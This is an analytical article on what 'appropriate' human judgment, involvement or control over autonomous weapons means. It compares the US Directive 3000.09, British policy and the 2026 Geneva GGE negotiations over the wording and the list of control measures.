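# "Appropriate human involvement" in autonomous weapons: whether an off switch or human-set targets is enough

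## What an autonomous weapon is and when people take part in its use

An autonomous weapon is one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Governments that develop such weapons often promise to keep "appropriate" human judgment, involvement or control over them. They differ in which of these words they use and in what they think the promise requires. Some hold that it is enough for people to set the targets in advance, others that it is enough for people to be able to switch the weapon off. Critics accept neither, at least not without tight limits on where and for how long the weapon operates. Understanding the disagreement requires some knowledge of how the weapons work and when a person can still change what happens.

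### What makes a weapon autonomous

A weapon counts as autonomous because of what it does, largely regardless of how sophisticated it is. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, explains the mechanism in full in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person activates the weapon. Its sensors then measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a target profile, a general description such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not choose the particular object, and probably will not know beforehand which one will trigger a strike, or exactly where and when.

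States negotiate over these weapons in Geneva, where the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) drafts the text. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention, using three verbs where the ICRC uses two. The draft keeps a weapon in this category even if an operator has set the parameters of the target. A target description written by people in advance therefore does not make the weapon any less autonomous, though whether it makes the weapon's use acceptable is a separate question.

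An autonomous weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that a mine fits the definition as a very rudimentary autonomous weapon. Someone lays it, and a footstep or a wheel later sets it off. Air defences on warships and the systems on tanks that shoot down incoming rockets also fit the definition. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such defences against missiles that can arrive faster than a crew can respond.

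Experts disagree about whether a definition should reach that far. Scharre and Horowitz thought that a definition covering many existing weapons is "almost certainly wrong", since the worry is about future machines. Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, told the Lords committee that radar-homing missiles from the 1980s would fit many of the proposed definitions. He would rather write rules for AI anywhere in the targeting process than define a class of weapons. Hinds was comfortable with a wide category, and would regulate all of it and prohibit the worst part. The wide category is probably better for judging human control, because a mine and a modern drone raise the same question about who chose the victim, and there are decades of experience with the older weapons.

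A weapon counts as autonomous if it chooses the particular target itself. Scharre and Horowitz give the example of the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which falls outside the category. A submarine crew found an enemy ship and fired at it; the torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of the propeller. The crew had chosen that ship, and the microphones only corrected their aim. The crew of the Israeli Harpy, by contrast, chooses only a type of target. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes the Harpy in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). It is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it detects something to attack, and its crew can launch it without knowing where any radar is. It compares the signals it picks up with a stored library of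 enemy air-defence radars and dives on a match, or breaks off if the radar stops emitting. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair of the GGE drew the same line in September 2026, distinguishing a formation that the attackers have identified themselves from a class of objects within which the weapon selects its target. Autonomy in navigation alone does not count, and neither does software that only advises the people who select targets.

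Armed forces currently use autonomous weapons more narrowly than the definition allows. The ICRC reports that they typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians or behind barriers that keep civilians out, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they caused led states to write treaties about them. These limits may not last, since the ICRC also sees armed forces widening both the types of target and the situations of use. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group on weapons policy, told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that he regards missile defence as effectively controlled. He is more concerned about loitering munitions, because users become less able to predict what the weapon will do as the area and the flying time grow.

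### Where a person can act

Suppose a commander releases a drone over a marked area to strike armoured vehicles. The drone carries cameras and a target profile for such vehicles, and an operator can recall it by radio. Daragh Murray, a law lecturer at Queen Mary University of London, told the Lords committee that when people speak of autonomous weapons, they usually have in mind something similar, a drone that identifies enemy tanks and engages them.

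People begin to shape the strike long before launch. Engineers choose the sensors and build the profile. Someone also sets how confident the drone must be of a match before it attacks, which Sari lists among the tasks that people necessarily perform in advance. With a lower threshold, the drone will miss fewer tanks but may also hit some tractors.

Designers also build the screen on which the operator will later watch the drone, and a bad screen can lead even a good operator to make mistakes. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) gives the example of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew, but civilian accident investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The designers were far from the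 scene by then, and DiNapoli argues that inquiries tend to overlook people in their position.

The next stage is approval. Under the GGE draft, states should conduct a legal review before they deploy a weapon, test it in realistic simulations, train the people who will use it, and review it again after any change that significantly affects how it finds and attacks targets. Reviewers judge a type of weapon in its expected uses, without knowing the specific places where it will be used.

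For the operation itself, a commander chooses targets and limits. In NATO's procedure, as Sari describes it, political guidance first settles which sets of targets may be attacked. Staff then find candidates, test the intelligence and confirm that each candidate is lawful. Just before firing, the crew must confirm that what they are about to attack is the listed target. With the drone, no person makes that last check. Instead, the commander relies on mission parameters that restrict the drone to armoured vehicles inside the marked area, for a set number of hours and attacks.

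A person must launch the weapon, but the attack can then go ahead without further human action. An operator may supervise the attack and abort it, but how useful this is depends on the equipment. The Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile has a communications link through which a crew can redirect it in flight, while "fire and forget" missiles have none. Scharre and Horowitz note that operators of ship and base defences may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement but can stop the system from continuing. A timer that disables a drone after a set period also ends the danger, but it differs from an off switch controlled by a person because nobody exercises judgment when the timer runs out.

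The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2022), groups the opportunities for human control into control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment of use, and control through interaction with the weapon while it operates. Only interaction during use is direct control. In the other two, people plan, design and set limits beforehand, and the weapon then operates within those constraints, so their control is indirect. Much of the argument about "appropriate" involvement is about how far indirect control can substitute for direct control.

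### Why the "loop" labels mislead

Officials usually describe a person's part in relation to a "loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack. DiNapoli quotes definitions that Human Rights Watch published in 2012. A human is *in the loop* if the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, *on the loop* if an operator oversees the weapon and can override it, and *out of the loop* if the weapon does both with no human input.

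Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on which cycle one has in mind. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside its fighters, and in 2022 its then secretary, Frank Kendall, described the fighter pilot as "calling plays" for them. DiNapoli finds that authorities disagree about whether such a pilot is in the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. The former judge James Baker holds that a person is always in it, since people wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. All three labels can apply to the drone over the marked area. Its commander is in the loop of the mission, its operator is on the loop of each strike, and if the radio link fails, everyone is out of the loop.

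The labels also do not specify when a person must make the decision. Scharre and Horowitz count a person as in the loop whenever that person has decided on the specific target. By this definition, a pilot who fires a homing missile at an enemy aircraft is in the loop even if nobody can recall the missile. So is a crew that fires a cruise missile at a building several hours' flight away, though the crew may not have current information about what is in or beside the building when the missile arrives. Having a person "in the loop" therefore does not guarantee that anyone can stop the weapon or that the person's information is up to date.

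The labels also set no standard for the quality of human involvement. The US Army's C-RAM gun detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds and fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds at them. An operator presses a button to authorise the firing, with almost no time to think. Some writers call that operator "in the loop", while others say a person in that position is really out of it. DiNapoli complains that the label applies equally whether the human is awake or asleep at the switch. He wants the Pentagon to drop the labels, which seems reasonable for weapons this complicated. It is more useful to ask what a person knew, when they knew it, and what they could still change.

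### What the law asks of people

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, imposes three duties that matter most here:

- Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objects. Civilians and their property are off limits, and so are soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.
- Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
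- Precautions in attack means doing everything feasible to check that the target is military, choosing weapons and methods that spare civilians, and calling the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

Distinction is easy to apply to a tank, which is a military object by nature and will still be one in an hour. A civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers is a lawful target only while it serves that purpose. The ICRC warns that a weapon aimed at soldiers' utility trucks could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. It considers an attack indiscriminate if a commander activates a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it. Proportionality is harder to judge, even for a tank. A tank outside a clinic may match the same target profile as a tank in an empty field, but the lawful decision may be different.

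The GGE wrote in its draft that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A drone can neither obey nor break the law, so a person has to make sure that the attack is lawful, but there is dispute about when they must do so.

The ICRC says that the user must assess the legality of every strike that could follow when activating the weapon, across its whole area and period of operation, and allow for foreseeable changes. It concedes that this is possible only under strict limits. Sari replies that nobody can complete the assessment at that point, because the duty to verify concerns the particular object, and there is no object to verify until the weapon has detected one. A user can know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object a sensor later detects is a launcher or, in his example, an ice-cream van.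 Sari would let the machine carry out some of the checks if its performance is predictable enough, while the legal obligation stays with the people who deploy it.

Forty minutes after launch, the drone's cameras detect a shape that matches the target profile, at the edge of a village inside the marked area. The commander approved armoured vehicles as targets, the area and the hours, but has never seen this vehicle. Did the people who described the target choose what the drone is about to hit? The operator has a working radio link, perhaps a picture, and a few seconds to act. Does the link give the operator control over this strike, or only over what the drone does afterwards?

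## The wording of American and British policy

Under American policy, the answer for the drone depends on whether its design lets the commander and operator exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The British test is whether the weapon has "context-appropriate human involvement". Different rules surround these similar phrases, and the two governments could put the same drone in different categories.

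### The American directive

The American phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon order that binds the armed forces but is not a statute. The central clause of the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), provides that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "shall" let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), issued that January, changes only "shall" to "will" in that clause.

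The clause is a rule about design, and a weapon satisfies it if commanders and operators can exercise judgment when they use it. A separate paragraph requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with "appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The armed services must also certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate levels of judgment. None of these provisions specifies how much judgment a particular attack needs, and the 2023 glossary has no entry for "appropriate", "levels" or "judgment".

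The glossary is much more exact about human-set targets. A weapon is only semi-autonomous if it engages individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. The drone looking for armoured vehicles in a marked area is therefore autonomous under the directive, however carefully its commander drew the area. Missiles that find their target only after launch are still semi-autonomous if the crew follow procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker will have only the selected targets in view when it switches on. The same missile could presumably be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on how a crew uses it.

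The department set engineering requirements alongside the central clause. Weapons must go through rigorous checks of hardware and software and realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, including analysis of unanticipated behaviour. After later changes, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work. Under the department's 2023 definition, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, not reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

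The weapon must also complete its engagements within a time frame, and since 2023 within a geographic area, "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain more operator input before continuing. This is probably the directive's most useful rule for a weapon like the drone, because it makes the weapon's limits depend on what a person decided. However, the rule sets no maximum time or area. A commander who wants a drone to search a whole province for two days complies with this rule if the drone stays inside the province and stops on time. Nobody needs to be present when the drone reaches those limits, because it can comply by ending the engagement itself.

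Other provisions come closer to requiring an off switch. Trained operators must have clear procedures to activate and deactivate the system's functions. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the 2023 text incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. The department reserves the term "operator-supervised" for weapons whose operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Autonomous weapons that aren't operator-supervised are allowed, but they usually need approval from senior officials.

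### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. Under the 2023 text, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. In the first review, the officials verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate levels of human judgment, that the weapon stays within its limits of time and area, and that its targeting logic accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The second review requires a completed legal review and demonstrations that the equipment, doctrine and training together allow such judgment. An approved weapon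 must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments or targets change substantially.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. Supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as are autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic jamming. The directive doesn't cover mines at all.

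The department changed several of these rules between the two versions:

| Rule | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | To give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area, and other environmental and operational constraints |
| Exempt defensive systems | Supervised defence of crewed bases and platforms, but not against human targets | Supervised defence of bases and platforms with people on board, and of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, against equipment only |
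| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select new targets by itself | No such sentence, but a weapon with any autonomous mode loses the semi-autonomous exemption |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Covers the senior review but not the legal review | Covers the senior review, with no exception stated for the legal review |

Some of the changes tighten the rules and others loosen them. The limit on area tightens them, since a weapon that keeps to its time limit can still do a good deal of harm in the wrong place. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels loosens them, because it removes the senior review from a class of weapon that will grow as armed forces buy more drones. The change to the waiver probably matters less than it seems to, because a separate paragraph of the 2023 directive still requires the armed services to conduct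 legal reviews. The deputy secretary of defense grants the waivers, and members of Congress have drafted a requirement to give notice of them (*Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies).

People close to the directive disagreed about how much the revision had changed. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that a defence official described it as a clarification, not a major change. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) introduces it as the first major update since 2012. Paul Scharre had led the working group that drafted the original directive. The official was right about the central clause, which the department still had not defined after ten years of development in AI.

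### How the United States explained the clause

The fullest official explanation is *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper the United States submitted to the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva. It calls "appropriate" a flexible term because there is no "one-size-fits-all" level of human judgment. The appropriate level can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare, and even between functions of a single weapon.

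In the American view, less human involvement is sometimes more appropriate. The paper's examples are the Phalanx gun, the Aegis system on warships and the Patriot air defence system, all of which can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner. It predicts that such situations will become more common as engineers improve autonomous functions. What counts as appropriate therefore changes with the technology, and the paper anticipates a shift towards less manual control.

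The paper doesn't explain what it means by "levels" of judgment. It treats the level as something that varies, but sets no minimum and describes no scale for measuring a weapon. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the United States rejected a definition of autonomous weapons based on "levels" of autonomy, arguing that technical criteria may become obsolete. It preferred to define the weapons by their function of selecting and engaging targets. That is sensible for a definition, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a given level of judgment is too low.

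The account of "judgment" is more substantial. The diplomats wrote that an operator might have meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon and still exercise "little, if any, judgment" if the operator only presses a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike. Automation can also improve judgment by taking over basic tasks and giving the operator time to understand the wider situation. It can even serve human intentions by taking control away. Their example is an Air Force system that takes the controls when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground and returns them once the danger has passed.

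The example of the reflexive operator is a good argument against any policy that requires only a person at a console. The aircraft example is a weaker guide to weapons. Every pilot wants to avoid hitting the ground, so the machine can always act on the same intention. Whether a commander wants to attack a vehicle at the edge of a village depends on what else is there.

The paper also describes how people can exercise judgment before launch. They might confine a weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, much as gunners shell a piece of ground. They might also give it sensors for a signature that civilian objects rarely have, such as the emissions of a military radar. The machine doesn't need to make a legal assessment, because people have limited it so that whatever it hits should be a lawful target. When a missile "selects" a target that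 matches its programming, the United States does not regard this as delegating the decision to a machine. Commanders must still make the legal judgments, and they and the operators remain accountable.

Both examples are favourable, because the area or the signature is nearly enough to distinguish military targets from civilians. The paper concedes elsewhere that an attack on an authorised target may still be "unintended" if the facts change significantly between authorisation and engagement, for instance because the parties have negotiated a ceasefire. The only remedy it mentions there is the directive's rule that a weapon must finish within the set time or seek new input. That rule would help if the commander had set a short limit, but if the ceasefire came an hour into a two-day mission, the weapon would still be within its limits.

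Much of the paper argues against "human control", the term that many other delegations preferred. The United States objected that people interpret the term differently, that methods of control are specific to each weapon, and that existing treaties require distinction, proportionality and precautions, with control only a means to those ends. The example of the reflexive operator gives this objection some force. But "appropriate levels of human judgment" is also open to different interpretations, and judgment is harder to observe from outside than control. An inspector can check whether a radio link works much more easily than whether an operator thought about the target.

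### Pressure to rewrite the directive in 2026

In 2026 the directive became the subject of open political dispute. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The update must account for the rapid development of AI, respect the chain of command, and fit a general policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while keeping AI reliable, steerable and controllable.

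The memorandum does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" or order it deleted or redefined. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed, which is closer to supervision with an off switch than to judgment over each use of force. It also requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. This requirement followed a dispute earlier in the year between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic after the company refused to drop contractual safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

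A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to object to the pace of the update. He worried that rushing it could shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment, and that adversaries might deliberately provoke accidents with weapons fielded in haste. In late July, while the update was still pending, Noah Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued for a narrower revision that would tighten the definitions. The update was due in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

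The Senate Armed Services Committee moved to put the standard into law in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. The draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association. This is stronger than the directive, which asks for designs that allow people to exercise judgment. The draft would also require supervision by human operators, a means to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how the weapon selected its targets. The law would therefore require both an off switch and human judgment, though the draft, like the directive, does not define "appropriate". The same draft urges the department to make the most of autonomous weapons, so the committee evidently did not see these requirements as an obstacle to them.

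### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

British officials defined autonomy very differently. In 2011 the Ministry of Defence reserved the word for systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction", a definition that *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* criticises for implying something close to general artificial intelligence. British diplomats were still describing autonomy in similar terms in 2017, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter on the Geneva talks. The radar-hunting Harpy would not have counted as autonomous under this definition, because it cannot understand intent. The definition was so strict that Britain could disclaim autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon it had.

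Ministers in those years usually promised that British weapons would remain under human control. By 2021 the wording had changed from "control" to "involvement", which is a looser word. Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, told the House of Lords that year that British forces do not use systems that employ lethal force without "context-appropriate human involvement".

The Ministry of Defence set out the policy at more length in June 2022, in an annex to *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, its policy paper on military AI. The ministry opposes systems that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle", and holds that they could not satisfy the principles of IHL. It does not rule out AI in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The human involvement in those weapons could be real-time supervision or control through operational parameters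 that people set beforehand, but the ministry does not say when this indirect control would be enough.

When members of Parliament and peers have asked what the phrase requires, ministers have answered that the right kind of involvement depends on the system and the circumstances of its use. That is reasonable enough, since an anti-missile gun and a loitering munition need different arrangements. But ministers repeat the word "context" without listing which features of it matter, such as the presence of civilians or the length of the mission, or saying how each should affect the decision.

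In its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, the Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee urged the government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons and proposed one. Under its definition, a weapon is fully autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force and no operator needs to step in again. This is very close to the American definition. The government declined in its February 2024 response, concerned that a narrow definition might soon be out of date and hinder international negotiations.

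The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the phrase. That November the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that requires the main branches of defence to appoint senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 then called for much wider use of uncrewed and autonomous systems, so the phrase will have to cover more weapons, and more kinds of them, than when Goldie used it.

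### Judgment and involvement compared

The American term, "judgment", sets a stricter requirement than the British term, "involvement". The American working paper describes a person who presses a button reflexively. That person is involved in the strike but fails the American test, because pressing a button takes no thought. Whether the same person would fail the British test depends on the word "meaningful", which appears in the 2022 annex but not in the shorter formula that ministers tend to use. Without that word, nothing in "involvement" seems to exclude the button-presser.

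The American clause concerns judgment over the use of force and names commanders and operators as the people who must be able to exercise it. The British annex covers the weapon's whole life, from design onwards, but does not name anyone. Its wider coverage is an advantage because many of the decisions that shape a strike are made long before launch. However, a government could count the work of engineers and testers towards the required involvement and ask correspondingly less of the people who launch the weapon. The two policies differ less in practice than in wording, since the American working paper also recommends attention to every stage from research to the decision to abort, and Directive 3000.09 regulates most of those stages.

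Neither government has set a minimum for human involvement. The American term "levels" implies that human judgment comes in amounts, and the British term "context-appropriate" implies that the amount should depend on the circumstances. The American policy partly makes up for the lack of a minimum by requiring named officials to decide twice that a new autonomous weapon allows enough human judgment, and by requiring the weapon to stay within limits on time and area. The British annex has no comparable list of approvals or limits, so more depends on the ministry's assessment of each case.

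In practice, the two governments differ most in what they call autonomous. For the Pentagon, a weapon is autonomous if it selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator, even when an operator is watching and could override it. Human supervision may exempt the weapon from senior review, but it still counts as autonomous. Britain identifies fully autonomous weapons by their lack of context-appropriate human involvement, and says that it has none and does not intend to develop any. The American working paper lists the Phalanx gun among "defensive autonomous weapon systems". The Royal Navy also carries the Phalanx, but Britain can still say that it has no fully autonomous weapons because it regards the crew's involvement as appropriate.

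The two governments would disagree in the same way about the drone over the marked area. An American programme manager would have to treat it as autonomous, because its targets are armoured vehicles as a class rather than a specific group, and would need approval from the senior officials. A British minister could judge that setting the area, hours and target profile is sufficient human involvement, and truthfully report that the drone is not fully autonomous under the British definition. To dispute this, a critic would have to show that the involvement was inappropriate, and British policy provides no agreed test for that.

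## The wording agreed in the Geneva weapons talks

Governments have looked for a shared test in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In September 2026 the treaty's expert group, the GGE, nevertheless adopted a report that calls for "control and human judgement" over autonomous weapons. Campaigners had wanted "meaningful human control". The draft of December 2025 had "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but in the last week of talks negotiators moved "human" so that it comes after "control".

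### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 briefing on British policy. The group wanted people to control individual attacks, and it used "meaningful" to rule out cases where a person presses a button by reflex. American diplomats later cited such cases as an objection to the word "control". Also in 2013, the CCW's members told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

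The Red Cross and many governments took up the campaigners' phrase, but the CCW never agreed to it. In 2019 its members instead adopted eleven guiding principles. Under these, people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. "Human-machine interaction" should ensure that the weapons are used lawfully. The principles mention control only as part of a "chain of human command and control", which describes a military hierarchy and doesn't specify what control a person should have over a weapon. "Interaction" is even looser than the British "involvement", since anyone who launches a drone has interacted with it. Russia and the United States had resisted stronger wording. At an earlier session, both objected to references to human control as a critical issue for discussion, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue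 to block concrete measures*.

In 2023 the members gave the group the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Delegates could therefore draft clauses without first deciding whether they belonged in a treaty, a political declaration or something else. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it between rounds of talks. That year the United States and Russia proposed changes that, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3*, significantly weakened the text's prohibitions and regulations.

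The adjective "context-appropriate" was an attempt at a compromise between supporters of human control and developers of autonomous weapons. In 2025, Robert in den Bosch asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes the alternative he offered, which was to read the new phrase as accepting that people can sometimes exercise control earlier, before the weapon has selected anything. He also asked which features of the context should determine how much control people need and when. Supporters of human control would keep the word "control", and developers would get an acknowledgement that it can take place before launch.

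Both sides had reservations about the wording. Belgium told the group in September 2026 that even "human judgement and control" was a compromise for the many delegations that had started from "meaningful human control". The United States said it had long had concerns about "context-appropriate" and wanted the term explained. Still, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, and Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 a year later.

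### Why the order of the words mattered

By the final week, the main clause of the draft report no longer included the adjective. It called for "human judgement and control", and a separate paragraph dealt with context. On 1 September, in den Bosch proposed reversing the nouns, to "control and human judgement". He said some delegations found it unclear and ambiguous to put "human" directly before "control". His explanation and the debate that followed are in machine-made transcripts, which the United Nations published as *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

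In the old word order, "human" naturally describes both "judgement" and "control", but in the new one only the judgement has to be human. A timer, a boundary in the software or a sensor that breaks off an attack could then count as control, even if nobody can communicate with the weapon.

The United States welcomed the change for roughly this reason. Its delegate said the group had never agreed on the term "human control", and that armed forces had built automated controls into weapons for decades to put human judgments into effect. Britain also supported the new order and said human mechanisms were only one part of the controls the law may require. Israel thought the old order encouraged people to read in a duty of continuous human control. Japan and Australia also backed the reversal, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon.

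Pakistan made the clearest case against the reversal. It argued that only people can draw the boundary, limit the flying time, set the target profile and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. Describing only the judgement as human, in its view, would suggest that a machine could control itself. Sri Lanka worried that courts would struggle to assign criminal responsibility, which depends on what a person intended and knew, if control became a purely technical matter. Norway wanted to keep the point that people must be able to apply the outcome of their judgements to the weapon. China also preferred the old order, although it wanted to loosen several of the practical measures that followed. Norway and Bulgaria were willing to accept the reversal if the rest of the package protected the human role.

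Pakistan is right that people install every automatic control. But once the drone is launched, its boundary and timer work the same way whether or not anyone is paying attention, and the delegations disagreed about whether that is enough. The new order makes it easier for a government to argue that it is. A government whose drone has a boundary and a timer but no radio link can cite the controls in the machine and the commander's judgment before launch.

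In den Bosch intended a second sentence to compensate for the reversal, and he presented the two as a package. Under the second sentence, people would exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects of the attack that it would comply with IHL. Delegations on both sides of the debate objected to this proviso. The United States said that the law requires people to make certain judgments in good faith, but not a specific determination of legality, which may not always be possible in practice. Israel argued that requiring such a determination contradicted the idea of indirect control.

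Norway and Pakistan thought the proviso too weak because a commander could satisfy the paragraph by deciding before launch that the attack would be lawful, whatever happened next. Norway pointed to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, whose duty of constant care requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Pakistan distinguished care from capacity, the actual ability to act, because a commander can take care even if nobody is able to restrain the weapon.

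Ireland proposed requiring people to retain the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore and Finland objected that this came close to demanding constant human control. Norway read the proposal more narrowly, as requiring that people be able to apply a fresh judgment to the weapon whenever the law requires one. On this reading, the crew of the drone over the marked area would probably need a working link if they expected civilians to pass through, but might not need one for a short flight over an empty desert.

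### The measures of control

The main clause is abstract, and the list of measures beneath it gives the practical content. The rolling text of 18 December 2025, which GGE on LAWS delegates had provisionally accepted, listed five measures. The table compares them and some related clauses with the chair's drafts of 1 and 3 September 2026. Delegates continued to negotiate this part in informal meetings after those drafts, so the adopted wording may differ in places.

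| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Chair's drafts, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" | Control and human judgement are needed, and people exercise control directly or indirectly |
| Force of the list | States "should" ensure control through measures that include those below | The measures "include" those below, with neither "should" nor "must" |
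| Responsible command | A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics | Kept, but divided into two items |
| Scale of the operation | Limits on types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Limits on types of targets, duration and area |
| Mission parameters | The weapon cannot significantly change them without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning | No substantial (later "material") change unless a human makes or authorises it |
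| Deactivation | Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Timely deactivation or neutralisation |
| Perimeter and targets | Operation within a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only | No separate measure |
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Deleted |

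In den Bosch removed the limit on the number of engagements because delegates disagreed about whether the text needed it when it already limited the scale of the operation. Turkey supported the deletion because the number is hard to fix in advance when many weapons operate together, and Denmark also welcomed it. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted the limit back. Norway accepted that "scale" covers the point in principle, but argued that requiring a weapon to seek fresh authorisation after a set number of attacks is a very practical way to keep the results in line with what the commander intended. The campaign Stop Killer Robots said that a weapon able to make unlimited attacks seemed neither lawful nor acceptable. The deletion makes no difference for a single drone that destroys itself when it strikes, but with a large group of drones or a vehicle with plenty of ammunition, one launch decision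 could then lead to dozens of strikes within the permitted area and hours.

The rule about military objects, which also set a perimeter, had disappeared before the final week. Losing the perimeter matters less than losing the limit to "military objects", because the measure on scale still covers the area of operation. IHL already forbids attacks on civilian objects, so the limit adds something only if it is narrower than existing law. The ICRC wanted it to allow attacks only on objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not on civilian objects that become targets through their use or location. Read literally, the December wording also ruled out attacks on soldiers, who are not objects. A government could have read the limit as narrower than existing law or as a restatement of it, but it was the only measure on the list that might have excluded whole classes of lawful target.

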